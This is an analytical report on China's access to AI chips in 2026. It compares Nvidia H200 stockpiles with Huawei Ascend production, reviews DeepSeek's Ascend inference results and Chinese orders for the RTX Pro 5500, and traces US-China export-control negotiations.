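The 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong amount to 600,000 H100-equivalents, because the H200 and H100 have the same arithmetic speed. Matching that would take about 790,000 Ascend 910Cs, at 0.76 H100-equivalents each, or 1.2 million Ascend 950s, at 0.5 each.

At 4.8 terabytes a second each, 600,000 chips have a combined memory bandwidth of 2.88 million terabytes a second. Dividing that total by each Ascend's bandwidth gives the second row below. The last column compares the stock with Epoch AI's estimate of everything Huawei will make in 2026.

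| To match 600,000 H200s in | 910Cs needed | 950PRs needed | 950DTs needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 790,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 68% |
| Memory bandwidth | 900,000 | 1.8 million | 720,000 | 75% |

The stock therefore equals eight or nine months of Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so the stock would equal between six and seven months of their combined production.

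The shortage of the most useful chip is worse than the average. The 950DT is the closest Ascend to an H200 for decode, and Huawei would need 720,000 of them to match the stock's bandwidth. Making that many would take more than two years at the 2026 rate of 320,000 a year, or three years with only Chinese memory.

The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029.

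### Leaving CUDA

CUDA includes a programming language and large libraries of ready-made routines, called kernels, for the calculations AI models use most. Nvidia and its customers have spent years making these kernels fast. To run on an Ascend, a program that uses them needs new kernels written for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA.

Inference software greatly affects how fast a chip runs. In SemiAnalysis tests cited by Epoch AI, an Nvidia Blackwell rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Since software can make nearly a fivefold difference on Nvidia's hardware, poor software could easily keep an Ascend chip from reaching its rated speed.

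Huawei released CANN in 2018, but it is still much less mature than CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Huawei has tried to make switching from CUDA easier by giving the 950 hardware support for CUDA's style of programming, even though this takes up some of its limited silicon.

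CUDA doesn't make every new model run smoothly either. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that Nvidia's own inference software worked badly with DeepSeek V4 when it was released, and that the firm's staff had to repair part of the code. On the day V4 came out, Huawei's documentation described how to run it on Ascend chips. That took cooperation between Huawei and DeepSeek, which a smaller AI company might not get.

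DeepSeek is now doing some of the work that other companies would need to do to switch to Ascend chips. In September 2026 it published Ascend versions of several of its basic tools, and on 1 December it released DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve customers on Ascend. Other developers can use and change the code freely. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, presents the release as a way around the slow and costly work of adapting software tuned for CUDA.

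However, Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, told 科技日报 (*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, 2026) that DeepSeek had not published all the parts a full online service needs. The missing parts include the system that shares stored results between machines and the one that balances work among copies of the model. A company with good engineers can build these itself, but for others the switch is still expensive.

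### Inference today and on the roadmap

The best evidence on whether domestic chips can handle inference comes from DeepSeek. When it released its inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips, it also published two hours of data from a live service running its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950DTs. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek said the system was already handling substantial traffic.

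DeepSeek also compared the Ascend 950DT with an unnamed rival chip. Each Ascend brought in 117.9 yuan an hour, 37% of the rival's 318.1 yuan. In *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 赵 (2026) infers from the hardware listed with the code that the rival was probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, both Blackwell products.

The gap is wider when the chips are busier. The Ascend was 7% behind with eight users and 64% behind with 256, according to 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. One would expect this from a chip with fairly good bandwidth and weak arithmetic. The Ascend also did better in decode than in prefill, with 42% and 33% of the rival's output respectively, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026).

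DeepSeek's workload probably made the Ascend look slightly better than it is. About 97% of the input repeated text the system had already processed, so it could reuse stored results and skip most of the prefill, the stage where the Ascend is weakest. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) points out that the data cover one model on one type of machine, and that the revenue figures assume an 80% load. DeepSeek also had a commercial and political interest in a good result, although anyone with the hardware can test its published code.

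The Ascend 950DT is a better bargain than the B300 if it costs less than 37% as much to buy and run. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which would make the Ascend the worse bargain. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a forecast for 2026 that works out to only $8,000 a chip if Huawei sells 1.5 million. The 950DT presumably costs more than the average Ascend, so either chip could be the better bargain.

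Washington bars Blackwell data-centre chips from China, so the H200 is a more useful comparison for Chinese buyers considering the 950DT. DeepSeek gave no figures for the H200, but it has 60% of a Blackwell chip's memory bandwidth and about 40% of its arithmetic speed, so it might do 40% to 60% as much work. On that rough estimate, a 950DT does 60% to 90% of an H200's work, and a company would need 1.1 to 1.6 of them to replace each H200.

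For inference, the 950DT is already a good replacement for the H20, with equal bandwidth and three times the arithmetic speed. It is also an acceptable replacement for the H200 for companies with the right software. But companies can't get enough 950DTs, so a company offered H200s for inference would still gain computing power it could not easily buy at home.

Huawei's roadmap would remove most of the remaining difference between its chips and the H200. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 960 would match the H200's arithmetic performance, and the 970 would have three times the H200's memory bandwidth. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, the H200 will have little technical advantage for inference after 2027, and its remaining value will depend on how much HBM CXMT can make.

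### Training today and on the roadmap

The evidence that domestic chips can handle training is weaker. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

Huawei's chips have since managed a smaller job. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model after pre-training, the first stage, which gives it most of its knowledge and usually takes far more computing. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which is harder than adjusting a few, but 1,000 chips is a small test of reliability. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for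 China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether this is technically plausible. The number of chips is believable, since Huawei has put more than that in a single data centre. It is harder to know how often the run failed and how long it would have taken on Nvidia chips. If the claim is right, domestic chips can already train a large model, though perhaps slowly and at a high price.

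*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs in operation. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on the buildings and estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which Ascend chips were there.

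The Horinger campus has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Together, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have more than seven times the computing power of the Horinger campus and about half that of Colossus 2.

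Satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing, so Horinger is not evidence that anyone has trained a leading model there. Huawei's documents describe the servers as suitable for both training and inference. Horinger does show that Huawei can put more than 100,000 chips in one place, but the campus is still small by American standards.

DeepSeek seems ready to try again. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, together they would provide about as much as Horinger has now. They would also use half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. 赵 mentions several reports that DeepSeek will train its next generation of models on the next generation of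 Ascends. Shan and Patel expect the company to be using mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

For now, domestic chips are a poor replacement for H200s in training the most advanced models. Two Ascend 950s equal one H200 in 8-bit arithmetic, but a cluster with twice as many chips has more failures and more data to move, and the Ascend software is less reliable. A company with no other choice could probably accept these drawbacks for a model somewhat behind the best, but a company racing to match Anthropic or OpenAI would lose time it could not easily make up.

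Huawei's roadmap is less encouraging for training than for inference, because training a leading model requires many fast chips in one place. The first Ascend chip with arithmetic speed near that of Nvidia's B200 is the 970, due about four years after the B200. SMIC's process will improve by only about 20% over that period, so Huawei has to get most of the gain by packing more or larger dies into each chip, which makes assembly faults more likely. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

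A successful DeepSeek training run on 950DTs would change this assessment more than a new chip specification. It would show that Huawei's links and software can keep a very large cluster working for weeks. Other Chinese companies could copy the method, though they would still need the chips. Zhong argues that moving inference to domestic hardware can help, because it frees the best imported chips for training. Huawei may therefore help Chinese companies train better models well before they can train them on Ascends.

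## How much do Chinese companies still want foreign chips?

By October 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than 6 million of one model of Nvidia graphics card, about one and a half times the number of AI accelerators of all makes that IDC counted in China in all of 2025. Mainland traders were meanwhile asking roughly three times the previous year's price for H200s. These orders and prices are evidence of what companies such as ByteDance and Tencent want, but not of what the Chinese government wants, which has spent two years discouraging such purchases.

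### The RTX Pro 5500

The card is the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia introduced in September 2026 for powerful professional computers. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, reports that it has 21,760 computing cores, the same number as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090. The main difference is its memory, which is 84 gigabytes instead of 32.

Nvidia can sell the RTX Pro 5500 in China without an export licence because the card stays below the American limits. BIS's October 2023 rules exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their processing score is below 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so the limit is 0.6 petaflops for 8-bit numbers. The restrictions that stopped H20 sales in April 2025 also limit memory bandwidth, which Reuters reported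 that August as a limit of 1.4 terabytes a second. The card's bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes a second, according to 快科技's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026). Nvidia almost certainly chose that figure, 2 gigabytes a second below the limit, deliberately.

Three sources told Reuters that Chinese buyers want the cards mainly for inference. A medium-sized model fits in one card's 84 gigabytes of memory, and an operator can spread a larger one over a few cards. The cards are poorly suited to training because Nvidia's workstation cards of this generation lack the fast direct links that data-centre chips use to exchange results.

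Even for inference, the RTX Pro 5500 is not especially fast. If a model has to read 40 gigabytes from memory for each token, the card can produce at most 35 tokens a second for one user, compared with 100 for an H20. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is also better on paper, with 128 gigabytes of memory, slightly more bandwidth and, if Nvidia kept its card within the 4,800 limit, much faster arithmetic.

Chinese companies still ordered millions of these cards, most likely because their existing CUDA code runs on them and Huawei cannot make enough Ascend chips. Neither reason has much to do with the quality of Huawei's designs, so better specifications alone would not remove the demand.

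### What 6 million orders are worth as evidence

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, a total of over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. Nvidia told customers it could not guarantee it would fill them. One source said partners might get 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, and another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027.

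Bloomberg reported similar figures two weeks later. According to Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026), buyers expected to receive about 1% of their orders within four months, with several thousand cards arriving by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands around February. Deliveries might reach 700,000 by the end of 2027, about 12% of the total. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) attributes that last number to an internal projection by one of the main buyers.

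Bloomberg valued the orders at $70 billion. This is probably not a rise from the earlier $35 billion, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* presents it as one. The $35 billion covers three companies, while the $70 billion covers all Chinese buyers, whose orders had already passed 6 million in October.

Orders placed under rationing overstate what buyers want. If Tencent needed 50,000 cards and expected Nvidia to fill 5% of any order, it would have a reason to order 1 million. If every buyer did the same and guessed the percentage correctly, orders for 6 million cards would reflect a need for only 300,000 to 600,000. Some buyers may also have placed the same order with several distributors, intending to cancel the duplicates.

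The full 6 million is also implausible for physical reasons. Each card draws up to 600 watts, so together they would need up to 3.6 gigawatts before cooling, more than 20 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. Even with enough electricity, Chinese companies could not have installed that many cards quickly.

Even the low estimate of 300,000 to 600,000 cards is a lot of demand. At $11,400 each, they would cost $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion, more than Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. The true number is between the low estimate and 6 million, and probably much closer to the low estimate.

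Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed one of the orders on 13 October, for 20,000 of the cards (권, 2026, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*). At the price quoted to the big companies, the order would cost about $228 million. Tansun warned investors that shortages or foreign technology rules could delay or reduce the delivery.

### Why buyers who passed over the last card want this one

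A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, which performs about as well as the new card. They thought it was overpriced and hoped Washington would soon allow something better. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that this hope faded as the restrictions and the shortage of computing power persisted. The CAC's order to stop testing the older card must also have discouraged buyers.

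Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX Pro 6000D, and its price in China has doubled, according to 권. If it doubled from the original 50,000 yuan, it is now about 100,000 yuan (nearly $15,000), well above the $11,400 that the big companies were quoted for the new card. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* found the new card listed at $17,999 in November. A company that gets one for $11,400 could probably resell it at a profit, which is another reason to order more than it needs.

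This reversal is good evidence that Chinese buyers will accept weaker chips when better ones are scarce. In 2025 they could turn down a mediocre card because they expected to get H20s or H200s. By late 2026 few H200s were getting through, and a similar card looked acceptable. The 700,000 RTX Pro 5500s that might arrive by the end of 2027 would still have only about a third of the combined memory bandwidth of the 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong.

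### Beijing's response to the orders

The Chinese government seems to have left open whether companies may buy the card. On 27 September, three weeks before Reuters reported the orders, Liu wrote in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Beijing had signalled it "could allow" some companies to do so. Liu's two sources linked this to the shortage of computing power for chatbots and AI agents.

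A signal that purchases could be allowed is weaker than an approval, and no approval or refusal had become public by early December. Large companies would probably not have ordered $35 billion of cards if they expected a refusal, though an order they can cancel commits them to little. Nvidia still saw Beijing as an obstacle in November, when a spokesperson responded to Bloomberg's questions about the shipments by blaming both outdated American controls and China's own limits on American imports, according to Europa Press.

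Beijing doesn't need to decide yet, because Nvidia plans to send samples in December and start commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. The halt that Nvidia announced on 17 November doesn't settle the question either, since it concerned chips that need a licence.

In July, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference and to import H200s only for training. Companies want the RTX Pro 5500 for inference, so a decision to let in several hundred thousand would mean that officials had set that preference aside because of the shortage.

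### Prices on the unofficial market

By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one source in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The source said servers with Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

In a public tender, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an named a supplier on 21 October for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). The university is on the US Entity List. The tender result does not confirm that the cards arrived or where they came from.

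The table converts these prices at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, except for the 2025 price, which uses the rate at the time, about 7.1. The Blackwell row assumes eight chips per server.

| Chip | Date | Price per chip (yuan) | Price per chip (dollars) | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 in a server | October 2025 | about 250,000 | about 35,000 | worked back from the 2026 price |
| H200 in a server | October 2026 | over 750,000 | over 110,000 | asking price, one source |
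| H200 card | October 2026 | 437,350 | 64,000 | university tender |
| Blackwell in a server | October 2026 | over 2.5 million | over 368,000 | asking price, one source |
| RTX Pro 5500 | October 2026 | about 78,000 | 11,400 | price quoted for orders |

The university's price per chip is 42% below the server's. Part of the difference is that the server also includes ordinary processors, memory and the board that links the eight chips. The university also chose a somewhat slower version that plugs into a standard slot. But eight cards at its price would cost 3.5 million yuan, leaving at least 2.5 million (about $370,000) for everything else in the server, which seems too much. More likely, traders were asking for more than most buyers would pay, or the university got an unusually good price.

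Even the lower price is about 75% above what an H200 cost a year before with its share of a server included. Somebody was therefore willing to pay a large premium, and a public university was willing to do it openly. (In January, officials had reportedly mentioned university research as a possible exception to their restrictions on the H200.)

A premium shows that the keenest buyers value the chip at more than its normal price, but not how many chips companies would buy at that price. If only a few thousand H200s a month reach the open market, they go to whoever needs them most urgently, and the price doesn't show what Alibaba would pay for its 50,000th. It would also be a mistake to value the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong at 750,000 yuan each, because the price would fall sharply if they all entered the mainland.

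A premium alone also does not show who caused the shortage, but the dates help for the H200. In October 2025, Washington still barred the chip from China. A year later, it had licensed hundreds of thousands, yet the mainland price had tripled. The licenses did not lower the price, because Beijing was holding back imports while demand for computing power grew. The American ban is the more obvious cause of the Blackwell server shortage.

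### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use foreign chips without importing them. It can rent servers in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, send its data and code over the internet, and download the finished model. Because the chips stay outside China, the company does not need import approval. American controls had mostly concerned where a chip went and who bought it, which left room for remote use.

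Renting chips abroad works better for training than for inference. Distance hardly matters during a training run because no user is waiting for a reply. A chatbot with millions of users in China is harder to run from another country because replies take longer and Chinese law restricts sending personal data overseas.

The United States has now restricted this route too. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). It is too early to know how strictly BIS will apply the rule or how many data centres will turn Chinese customers away.

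Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the time between releases depended only on computing power, this would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power came from abroad. The share would be higher if some of that time goes on work that more chips would not speed up.

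The estimate describes the worst case for one company, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful. It also leaves out alternatives such as applying for H200s or moving some of Moonshot's work to Ascends. Still, it is more informative than an order for graphics cards because it expresses the harm of losing foreign chips as a delay. A year is a long delay for a company whose latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at coding in Moonshot's own tests, as Europa Press reported.

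Moonshot and other Chinese developers have also learned to get good results from fewer chips by improving their software. So far this doesn't seem to have reduced their demand for chips, perhaps because cheaper models attract more users, and serving more users takes more inference.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance planned to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers in response to new American restrictions, so the plans don't necessarily mean that they have lost interest in foreign chips. The Nvidia budget that Tencent was considering cutting covered renting as well as buying. A company that expects to lose its rented chips has to spend the money on something it can get, though its engineers may still prefer Nvidia.

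### Chips that arrive through intermediaries

Some chips reach China through middlemen and indirect routes, and whose rules this breaks depends on the chip. Getting a Blackwell server to Shenzhen this way violates American export controls. If Washington has licensed an H200 for a Chinese buyer, a trader who carries it over the border from Hong Kong mainly violates Chinese controls, although reselling it to a different buyer could also breach the American licence.

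American legislators mostly worry about the first kind. On 3 December, senators from both parties questioned Jensen Huang about the possible diversion of Nvidia's chips to China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

The prices suggest that diverted chips meet only part of the demand, since a plentiful supply would have brought the premium down. Diverted chips are also a poor substitute for a normal purchase. Traders tend to sell small batches, while a large training run needs thousands of matching chips at once, and Nvidia has said it provides service and support only for authorised products. A research group that needs two servers can manage with diverted chips, but ByteDance could hardly plan a data centre that depends on them.

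## What has Beijing asked for, and given, when chip controls were on the table?

Since May 2025 Chinese negotiators have repeatedly made concessions on rare earths and other minerals to get Washington to withdraw or postpone new export restrictions. There is little sign that they have given anything for Nvidia's chips. The one AI component they have reportedly asked for is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei needs to make its own processors.

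### Geneva and London, May and June 2025

In Geneva in May 2025, the United States and China agreed to cut tariffs that had risen above 100% on both sides. China also promised to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. American officials understood these to include a new licensing requirement for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. The joint statement did not mention chips.

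The agreement was in trouble within days. On 13 May BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export rules, and China's commerce ministry said the warning undermined the agreement. American officials complained that Beijing was approving rare-earth exports too slowly. Later that month Washington restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China.

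The new restrictions gave American negotiators something to offer when the two sides met again in London in June. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said beforehand that Washington might ease some chip controls but not those on the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that month that the two sides had not traded chips for rare earths. They traded magnets for software instead.

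### Did Beijing pay for the H20?

American officials changed their account in July, when Washington let the H20 back into China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the H20 controls had been a "negotiating chip" in Geneva and London. China's commerce ministry said on 18 July that the United States had decided on its own initiative to approve the sales, and urged it to remove other restrictions too.

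Each government had a reason to prefer its own version. Many members of Congress disliked the decision, and Lutnick could defend it more easily as a trade for magnets than as a favour to Nvidia. Beijing owed nothing in return if the Americans had acted on their own initiative.

The order of events fits the Chinese version somewhat better. Magnet exports to the United States rose more than sevenfold between May and June, according to Chinese customs data. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July and decided to allow H20 sales about two weeks later, a few days after Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House. By then each side already had what it was promised in London, and Nvidia's lobbying could explain the H20 decision without any Chinese request.

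Beijing's later behaviour also suggests that it did not give up magnets to get the H20. The CAC summoned Nvidia over the chip about two weeks after the announcement, and regulators soon asked companies to justify their orders. Beijing would have had little reason to do either if it had made that trade. Bessent may be right that American negotiators brought up the H20 in the talks, but it was probably an extra that Washington chose to give and later described as part of the deal.

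### The request for memory

On 10 August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the United States to relax its HBM controls as part of a trade deal, before a possible meeting between Trump and Xi. On the same day, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe.

The two positions are consistent if the aim is to make more Chinese chips. Nvidia's H20 competes with Huawei's Ascend for customers, while imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a component of the Ascend. By then Huawei was relying on its stockpile of foreign HBM.

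The evidence for the request is thin. One newspaper reported it from unnamed sources, and officials who talk to experts in Washington may be testing an idea rather than making a formal demand. But China had already shown that it cared about these controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM and more types of chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use all three.

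Washington did not relax the memory controls in the deal that autumn, or in the summits that followed.

### The mutual suspension of November 2025

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced its widest rare-earth controls yet. They would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with a separate review for materials used to make advanced chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff in response.

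Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States agreed to suspend its new ownership rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend the October controls for the same period. China also suspended the 2024 minerals ban and agreed to stop its investigations of American chip companies. The wider truce capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20%, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

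The ownership rule and the rare-earth controls were only a few weeks old, so suspending them mostly returned the two countries to where they had been in September. The suspensions did not loosen the older controls on AI chips, memory or equipment. The minerals ban, by contrast, was nearly a year old, and China had imposed it in response to the memory and equipment controls. Beijing in effect gave up that retaliation without getting those controls removed, though it got other concessions in the same package, including lower tariffs.

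In the DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes the Busan deal as a pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as a major escalation. His examples are American controls on semiconductors and chipmaking equipment, and Chinese controls on rare earths, magnets and critical minerals.

Before the Busan meeting, Trump suggested that he might discuss Blackwell chips with Xi. Afterwards he said they had talked about chips but not about Blackwell, and that China would take the matter up with Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump's senior advisers had talked him out of offering Blackwell.

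Five weeks later Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales and wrote that Xi had "responded positively". He named no Chinese concession in return. The only payment he announced was the American government's 25% share of the proceeds.

### Beijing, May 2026

By the time Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the US had issued licences for the H200, but no chips had arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined the presidential plane at a refuelling stop in Alaska, which led many people to expect a breakthrough.

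Before the visit ended, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg Television, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting" (Bloomberg Government, *Greer*, 2026). He also called allowing H200 imports a "sovereign decision" for China. Taipei Times (2026) reported that Greer thought the Chinese were "very committed to domestic production" and sometimes saw American technology as a threat to their own growth.

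Trump gave a less consistent account as he left Beijing on 15 May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that he first said the subject "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". He also told reporters that China had not approved the H200 "because they chose not to". Hunnicutt (2026) quotes the remark more fully, including Trump's explanation that the Chinese wanted to develop their own chips.

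These statements conflict less than they seem to. Greer's was about whether export controls came up at the formal meeting between the two leaders, while Trump's was about whether the H200 came up during a two-day visit. Greer also said that 15 to 17 American chief executives had spoken about their companies' issues on the Thursday. If Huang was one of them, the H200 could easily have come up without either government negotiating over it. None of the statements describes a Chinese request.

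The BIS tables released by the House committee already listed the American licences on 11 May, two days before Trump landed in Beijing, so Xi did not obtain them during the visit. Washington may have let the news out then for effect. Some reports treated the licences as a gift to Xi. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* calls them a partial commercial concession and says Washington cleared the sales shortly after the leaders met.

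Fudan University's analysis, a Chinese view of Washington's offer, criticises Greer and Trump for blaming Chinese buyers for the stalled sales without mentioning the American conditions, which include a share of the revenue and testing in the United States. From Beijing's perspective, accepting those terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. The analysis concludes that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access.

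Academics at a Chinese state university do not speak for the government, though they are unlikely to publish anything it strongly opposes. Even if their argument is right, Beijing might still welcome better terms but think it beneath itself to ask for them. The argument also does not explain why regulators held back the H20, which at first did not have to pass through an American laboratory.

### Washington, September 2026

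Xi's state visit to Washington produced more on AI and trade than on chips. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to prepare for it, with trade, AI and critical minerals on the agenda. The leaders held talks and a state dinner on 24 September.

The two governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also extended their one-year trade truce by only two months, from 10 November to 10 January 2027. That is too short for a company to plan around, but it suits negotiators who want to keep threatening new restrictions.

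Talks were to continue on AI and "technology transfer licensing", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The phrase could refer to American export licences for chips, or to Chinese companies licensing their technology to American ones, such as the battery designs Ford wants from the Chinese manufacturer CATL. The visit did not raise the American limit on chips. Two months later, the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

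### Shenzhen, November 2026

The third meeting of the year took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Huawei is based. The new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect the same day.

Bessent gave the clearest account of the outcome on chips, telling CNBC the next day that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him saying that China had placed few H200 orders while it built its own industry. Neither side announced looser controls or a Chinese commitment to buy.

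Trump was more encouraging about future sales, telling Fox News that in two or three years, if he was still in office, he would tell Nvidia to go ahead and sell Blackwell because it would have a newer product by then. Diniar (2026), in *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok*, points out that there had been no official decision. It is also unclear whether Trump said this to Xi. His term ends in January 2029, so only the earlier end of that range falls within it. Still, a president who says publicly that he expects to release a chip later gives the other side less reason to make concessions for it now.

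China's official summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls. It included a plan for "strategic stability" and a call for Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Dan Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group quoted there, counted "the easing of the technology embargo" among China's gains. That fits the H20 and H200 decisions better than November 2026, when Washington was tightening controls.

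Beijing has also made its AI commitments without getting chips in return. In May it agreed to government talks on AI and announced them before Washington did, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September it agreed to the safety channel. In November, according to Bessent, Xi and Trump agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

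These commitments were easy to make. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a channel for talks does not oblige anyone to stop anything. The commitments show that China will discuss AI risks without a chip concession, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would accept inspections or a limit on training without one.

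### What Beijing has pressed for instead

China has asked for more than access to AI chips, and it has made some of these demands openly and repeatedly. The table gives a clear example of each.

| Demand | When China made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls on HBM | August 2025, to experts in Washington, according to the Financial Times | Controls stayed in force |
| Normal trade in chipmaking equipment | March 2024, when the commerce minister raised lithography machines with the Netherlands | Dutch controls stayed in force |
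| Fewer Chinese firms on blacklists | April 2024, when Xi complained to Biden about the growing sanctions lists | Ownership rule suspended in 2025, but Huawei stayed on the list |
| No further export controls | November 2026, in protests by two ministries | The new rule took effect two days later |
| Lower tariffs | Throughout the talks from May 2025 | Lower rates under the truce, with more cuts under discussion |
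| A more favourable American position on Taiwan | November 2026, in the official summary reported by AsiaOne | Xi continued to press the point |

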